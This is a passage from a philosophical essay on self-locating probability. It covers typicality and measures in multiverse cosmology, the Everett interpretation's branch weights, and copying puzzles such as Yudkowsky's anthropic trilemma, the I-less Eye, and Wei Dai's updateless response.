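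The freedom to adjust weights can also protect bad theories. We can combine each colour theory with either of two assumptions, that you are typical of all observers or that you are typical of those who see red. On the second assumption, you were certain to see red even if only 100 cycles are red. If the four resulting frameworks each start at 25%, seeing red raises "all red" to only about 65%, instead of 91%. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) recognises this as a case of the Duhem–Quine thesis, that an experiment tests a theory only together with other assumptions, any of which might be at fault. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that frameworks with different assumptions about typicality can make the same prediction, so even a successful prediction may not identify the right framework.

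Srednicki and Hartle accept this. They see no reason to exempt typicality from testing, since any scientific assumption might be wrong, and they would judge a framework mainly by whether it keeps making successful predictions.

### Putting the measure into the theory

The physicist Don Page proposes a stricter rule in *Typicality Defended* (2007), his reply to Hartle and Srednicki. He says we should consider only theories whose probabilities for all the possible sets of data we might have add up to 1. "Someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" break this rule because, on the theory with 100 red cycles, each has a probability of almost 1, for a total of nearly 2. Page's rule would make a measure part of each theory, but it doesn't tell us which measure to include, because many different sets of probabilities add up to 1.

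Cosmologists need such an addition anyway if the universe produces infinitely many observers, because the fraction of them who see red then depends on how we count. In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) describe the rule for counting, called the measure, as "an integral part of a complete theory of cosmology" and propose to find it by elimination. They consider a rule that counts every observation made before some time *t* and then lets *t* grow without limit.

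Their example assumes a multiverse in which new regions like ours, called bubbles, keep forming at an exponentially growing rate, so most bubbles are young no matter when we stop counting. For each bubble as old as ours (13.7 billion years), there are about e to the power of 10⁶⁰ that are only 13 billion years old. A typical observer would live much earlier than we do and see background radiation much hotter than 2.7 kelvin. Bousso and colleagues conclude that this measure is wrong.

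A measure can therefore conflict with observation, but only if we expect to be typical according to that measure, so the conflict need not count against Adlam's claim that any weights will do. Srednicki and Hartle point out that even if we solved the problem of counting and knew what fraction of observers see 2.7, we would still have to assume that our own chance of seeing it equals that fraction. By the test for a hidden choice, putting a measure into the theory doesn't dissolve anything, though it does make the choice explicit and open to criticism. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017), by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, offers a Bayesian framework that makes sense of cosmologists' practice.

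### What survives without a measure

Adlam accepts much of the loss. If no division of credence among copies is compelling, the presumptuous philosopher was wrong to lecture the physicists, whichever measure she used. We also lose the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation because simulated people would outnumber the rest. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2021) introduces the indifference principle behind its version of that argument with an example of 100 hospital patients, where type A blood is four times as common as type B. If all you know is that you are one of the patients, the odds that you have type A are four to one. On Adlam's view, this reasoning is reasonable for blood type, which you inherited through a physical process, but not for simulations, because no process assigned you to a simulated or an unsimulated life.

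She keeps Carter's original principle, that we can observe only conditions compatible with our existence. It requires no measure, because it rules out some universes and doesn't divide credence among the rest. But she doubts that a multiverse can explain the value of a physical constant by making that value typical of what observers see.

Bousso and colleagues fear a much greater loss. Suppose one theory gives an electron a one-in-a-million chance of having spin up after a certain experiment, and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance of having spin down. You do the experiment once and get spin up, which would normally refute the first theory. But suppose ten million laboratories across the universe are doing the same experiment. On the first theory, the probability that at least one of them gets spin up is

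1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 = 0.99995

so if your evidence is only that someone got spin up, you have learned almost nothing. You would also have to know how many laboratories there are before you could interpret any result. Bousso and colleagues say this would end experimental science, and add that building a second laboratory would make the results of the first less conclusive.

Avoiding this result takes less than a correct measure. Before the experiment, the first theory gives every laboratory the same chance of getting spin up. If you give the laboratories weights ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, which add up to 1, your probability of seeing spin up is

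ξ₁/1,000,000 + ξ₂/1,000,000 + … = 1/1,000,000

whatever the weights are. You don't need to be typical, because every candidate for "me" was equally unlikely to see this. The weights only have to be independent of results that don't exist yet. Adlam would have to add this requirement, since the laws of probability alone would let you give most of your weight to whichever laboratories were going to get spin up. But it is much weaker than indifference.

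Her preferred way of updating, the two-step rule, is a bigger obstacle to science than her main thesis that no weights are compelling. Under the rule, you first eliminate the possible worlds in which nobody with your earlier evidence gets spin up. With ten million laboratories there are hardly any such worlds, so getting spin up barely counts against the first theory. Someone could accept the main thesis, reject the rule, and go on doing experiments.

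This rescue doesn't help when a theory implies different observations for different candidates. If the theory specifies which 100 cycles are red, every observer in those cycles sees red and no one else does, so your prediction depends entirely on how you weight the candidates. The same is true of Boltzmann brains and of a multiverse where the constants of physics vary from place to place.

### Many worlds

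On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, this problem affects every quantum experiment. When someone measures an electron that could have spin up or spin down, the world divides into branches, and a different version of the experimenter sees each result. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that our best physics, taken literally, implies this interpretation. Wallace thinks it likely that almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are really beliefs about where we are among the branches.

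We can't work out what to expect by counting branches. A description that distinguishes 100 branches will distinguish 10,000 if we add finer detail, and Wallace says there is not even an approximate fact about how many there are. So an Everettian can't follow Elga in giving every copy an equal probability. But quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight, the squared size of its amplitude, and Wallace identifies probability with this weight.

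Suppose two versions of the theory give spin up weights of 0.9 and 0.5. You repeat the experiment ten times and get spin up in nine of them. If the weights are probabilities, the results favour the first version by

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40

to one. But both versions imply that each of the 1,024 possible sequences of results occurs on some branch. If Adlam is right that nothing compels us to use branch weights as credences, the experiment doesn't favour either version. She had raised this problem about evidence for the Everett interpretation ten years before *Against Self-Location*.

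Wallace counts Adlam among the critics who judge the many-worlds interpretation by prior philosophical assumptions. He says that we normally let successful science correct our views about knowledge, and that no rival theory reproduces more than a fraction of what quantum mechanics predicts. This is a strong reply to someone who merely finds many worlds hard to believe, but it is weaker against Adlam because the successes Wallace cites are largely matches between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If every sequence of results occurs somewhere, these matches are evidence only for someone who already expects to be on a high-weight branch.

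Wallace can answer that everyone needs an assumption of this kind. Even in a single world, no experiment proves that we should be 90% confident of an event with a 90% chance, and he thinks Everettians may derive this principle from weaker assumptions than others need. Adlam would say that there is still a difference, because in a single world a physical process selects one result and our credence can follow that process, while in a branching world both results happen. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, calls this difficulty the incoherence problem and tries to solve it with self-locating probabilities that follow a pattern in the quantum state. An experimenter who has finished the measurement but not yet looked at the screen can wonder which branch she is on. Before the measurement, she knows that someone with her memories will see each result, so it is less clear what she could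 be uncertain about.

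## What to expect to experience after being copied

Anyone about to be copied by a machine would face the same difficulty as the Everettian experimenter. Suppose a woman will be copied tonight, and one of the two resulting people will wake in a red room and the other in a green one. Even if she has divided her property between them and turned down every bet, she may still wonder which colour she will see.

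The woman's question is about subjective anticipation, or what a person expects to experience next. Unlike Sleeping Beauty, who doesn't know where she is once awake, the woman knows exactly who and where she is, and there is only one of her tonight.

### A way to win the lottery

Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) shows how strange such expectations become if they depend on the number of copies. In its thought experiment, you are a computer program that can be paused, copied and restarted. You buy a lottery ticket and pause yourself before the draw. If you win, the computer makes many copies of you and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough to read "You won!" It then pauses them and merges them back into one. If you lose, the computer wakes you without copying you.

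Yudkowsky imagines a billion-to-one ticket and a trillion copies, but smaller numbers are easier to follow. Suppose the ticket has a one-in-ten chance and the winner becomes 81 people. If ten people try this and one wins, five seconds after the draw 81 people are looking at a winning ticket and nine at a losing one. So 90% of the people awake have won.

If the woman with the two rooms should expect red and green with equal probability, it seems you should be 90% confident of seeing a win. Once you have seen it, you can be sure you will still have won ten seconds later. So a little extra computing has apparently raised your chance of winning from 10% to 90%.

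### What each way out costs

You could accept this conclusion, but you would then be able to steer your future towards any event you liked by arranging to be copied if it happened. Nobody else would notice anything odd, since nine out of ten people who tried the trick would still lose. Yudkowsky calls this ability "anthropic psychic powers" and is reluctant to believe in it.

Bostrom suggested to him that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This fits the head count, because the merger leaves one winner among ten people. But it breaks the rule that links expectations at successive times. Someone who sees a win is certain to remain a winner, and someone who sees a loss is certain to remain a loser, so the rule gives

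P(win after 15 seconds) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

and Bostrom's answer is 0.1.

His figures are consistent with the laws of probability if they are the shares of winners among the people awake at each moment. The share falls from 81 in 90 to 1 in 10 because 81 winners become one. But the figures then describe two different populations, so they don't answer your question about what would happen to you.

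Treating the merger as the death of 80 people would also restore the original odds. A winner would have one chance in 81 of surviving it, so the odds of winning and surviving, against losing, would be 0.9/81 to 0.1, or one to nine. But Yudkowsky designed the merger to make it hard to claim that 80 people die. The computer compares the copies bit by bit and deletes the whole program if it finds a difference, so the person who wakes afterwards depends equally on all 81.

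A more drastic response is to deny that anyone has a personal future. In five seconds there will be someone with Yudkowsky's memories and there will be the singer Britney Spears. On this view, it makes no sense for him to expect to be the first rather than the second. The trick would then fail, but so would ordinary selfishness, since he would have no more reason to fear his own pain than hers. He finds this hard to accept. A commenter replies that Spears has none of his memories, so it is incoherent to talk about him becoming her. This seems right, but it doesn't help him choose between two copies who have his memories.

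You could instead deny that 81 identical copies have more experience between them than one person does. *The Anthropic Trilemma* raises two problems for this. First, in a universe large enough to contain every experience somewhere, you could no longer discount the chaotic experiences of Boltzmann brains for being rarer than yours. Second, the trick might still work if the computer showed each copy a slightly different scene, so that there were 81 distinct people for ten seconds, then made them all forget the difference and merged them.

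Quantum branching avoids the problem. If a branch with a weight of 0.1 splits into 81 branches, their weights still add up to 0.1, and merging them doesn't change the total. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable, but he doesn't see how a similar rule could apply to computers, whose owners can add processors or move them from one mind to another.

### A single thread

The trick also fails if your future follows only one branch each time you are copied. Your ticket has a 1/10 chance of winning, and if it wins, you are equally likely to become any of the 81 copies. Your chance of becoming a particular winner is therefore 1/810, but your chance of becoming some winner is 1/10 however many copies the computer makes.

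Someone who woke during the ten seconds and hadn't yet read the screen could still be 90% confident of having won. This doesn't contradict your 10%, because "I" now means whoever is speaking rather than, as it did before the draw, the person your thread would lead to. Most of the people awake are not on the thread of anyone who bought a ticket.

In *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability*, Simon Saunders defends similar expectations by elimination. He considers a man who will divide into two people. The man would expect to survive if he had only one successor, so it would be odd for him to expect oblivion just because he will have two. He can't expect to be both at once, since they will be different people. Saunders concludes that he should expect to become one or the other, with equal likelihood.

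The thread theory relies on something nobody could ever detect. All 81 winners have the same memories, and no process made one of them the real continuation. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) asks whether people who think the odds rise with the number of copies are picturing a "warehouse full of souls" waiting for suitable bodies. The thread theory also seems to need souls, though only one per ticket.

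### The I-less Eye

In the I-less Eye, a puzzle by the forum writer R. Wallace, you make 99 copies of yourself, one after another. After the first copying, you have an even chance of being the original. If you are, you have an even chance of still being the original after the second, and so on. Your chance of being the original at the end is therefore 0.5⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. But if a machine made all 99 copies at once, your chance would be 1/100, even though the same hundred people would exist afterwards.

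A commenter on *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* says that multiplying the halves is a mistake. *Anthropics*, a forum post about the puzzle, tries to explain why. After two copyings there are three people, and the newest falsely remembers going through the first copying. If you are equally likely to be any of the three, there is a 1/3 chance that this memory is false. If it is real, you are equally likely to be the original or the first copy, so each of these also has a probability of 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/100 for each of a hundred people. Repeated halving goes wrong because it assumes you really underwent every copying you remember.

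Commenters on the post point out that people may know more than this. Suppose the original has a tattoo that the machine can't copy, and everyone checks for it after each copying. After the second copying, the first copy knows that she doesn't have the tattoo, while the other two each have a credence of 1/2 that they do. No one ever has a credence of 1/3 or 1/4. The post's author concedes that the argument needs work.

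One commenter shows that both figures can be right. Suppose nobody can tell which copy they are, and each of the hundred people bets a charity's money on being the original. The charity breaks even if they treat the chance as 1/100. Now suppose you own an heirloom, and at each copying someone puts it in the room of one of the two resulting people, chosen at random. The chance that it stays with the original throughout is 0.5⁹⁹. The commenter adds that a bet the day before that you would turn up with the tattoo would have been certain to win.

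The halving is the wrong way to work out how many of the hundred people are the original, but it is correct for an heirloom handed on at random from person to person. A thread of experience would be like the heirloom. The answer in *Anthropics* doesn't refute people who believe in threads, but it does give them an unwelcome reason to care whether the machine makes its copies one by one.

### Expecting both rooms

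The woman could also refuse to choose between red and green. *Replication Ethics* (2017) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a person who divides will be neither of the resulting people, but should regard division as "about as good as ordinary survival". He argued that what matters in survival is the relation one has to a later person, and the woman will have that relation to both resulting people. She can therefore care about both without settling which she will be.

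Whether the woman can be uncertain about anything is disputed. In *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, Baxter (2026) reports Peter J. Lewis's argument that an informed observer expects each of her successors and has no unknown result to wonder about. The physicist Lev Vaidman accepts only the uncertainty that arises after the measurement and before the observer looks at the result. Ridley notes David Albert's objection that this comes too late, because the woman was already wondering the night before.

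Baxter thinks the woman can assign probabilities before she is copied. When four players are each dealt one of the four aces, someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 chance of getting it. Similarly, every result of a quantum measurement will occur, but each later observer will have a record of only one. Baxter admits that the players are distinct people before the deal, whereas the later observers all continue a single person, and suggests a new pronoun for them, "we-I". The pronoun lets the woman ask what "we-I" will experience, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. Baxter takes those from quantum mechanics, by postulating that branch weights are probabilities, and a copying machine has no such weights.

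Some physicists think we need a separate law for what to expect to experience after being copied. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2026) describes a device that copies a woman, Freya, inside a closed laboratory, so that one Freya is on the left and the other on the right. An outsider who doesn't know about the device will assign a probability to "Freya sees that she is on the right", but this probability is undefined because there is no longer a single set of observations for it to be about. In a second experiment, the two Freyas see rooms of different colours, forget what they saw, and merge. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) argues that "I was in the green room" is then ambiguous without an account of personal identity.

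In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a theory in which such a law is fundamental. Müller proposes that you are a pattern of information with no location in any world, and that a possible next state is more likely if a simpler program can generate it from your present one. These chances are supposed to be objective, although no outsider can directly check them. McQueen defends the ordinary view that the external world comes first. Müller's law would answer the woman's question, but it resembles UDASSA's simplicity measure turned into a law of nature, so it resolves the puzzle rather than dissolving it.

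### A habit from a life without copies

In a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Wei Dai suggests that anticipation is an adaptation that will start to mislead us once minds can be copied and merged. An animal that forecasts what will happen to its body is more likely to survive. Without copying, "What will I see next?" has always had one answer, so we never had to ask what made that answer correct.

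Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai favours, does not use forecasts of what you will experience. If the lottery pays £100 to whoever is left after the merger, a one-in-ten ticket is worth £10, with or without the copies. It would be worth £90 if copying raised your chance of winning to nine in ten. You might still pay for the copies if you thought ten seconds of joy for 81 people was better than ten seconds for one, but you could decide that without expecting to be any of them.

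Yudkowsky objects that we can use this theory to decide what to do but not to predict what we will see. When Wei Dai asks why that matters, he replies, "Because I care about what I see next." He also doubts that expecting something is just a way of caring about it, since he could not make himself expect to win by redefining "me" as whoever wins. He is right that this wouldn't work, because nine out of ten people who tried it would wake up to a losing ticket and be dismayed. But we can predict their dismay from a description of the ten people without the word "I", so it isn't evidence of a further fact about who each of them was going to be.

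A selfish person has a stronger complaint. He dreads tomorrow's toothache because he expects to feel it. If we tell him that anticipation matters only in how it affects his decisions, and that those depend on what he cares about, he can answer that he doesn't know what to care about until he knows which experiences will be his.

Wei Dai accepts that this is a real obstacle. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour, and you have time to make 99 copies of yourself who will escape. If you expect to be any of the 100 people with equal probability, copying reduces your chance of being tortured from 100% to 1%, although exactly as much torture takes place. Updateless decision theory can't determine whether you should make the copies until you state your preferences without mentioning anticipation, and many of our preferences are about what we expect to feel. Wei Dai considered choosing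 whichever preference would have the most evolutionary success, but found that this depends on which parts of reality one samples, and that choice is itself another measure. Twelve years later, he knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on the problem.

Parfit's view lets the victim care about all hundred people who will remember him. He can then see that making the copies spares nobody any pain, and ask whether 99 extra lives are worth having for their own sake. For someone who can think about his future this way, Wei Dai's reply does explain the question away, because it shows why there seemed to be one answer and leaves him with questions he can settle.

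A man whose concern for himself rests on anticipation can't make that exchange, and he still wants to know how frightened to be. But whatever he expects tonight, one person will be tortured and 99 will not, and all of them will remember having expected it. If he is 1% confident of being tortured, nothing that any of them feels will show whether that was the right level of confidence. He would have to argue that "What will I feel?" is a fundamental question whose answer isn't contained in any description of the hundred people. Wei Dai replies that evolution would have given him this conviction whether or not it was true, which is a reason to distrust it but doesn't prove it false.
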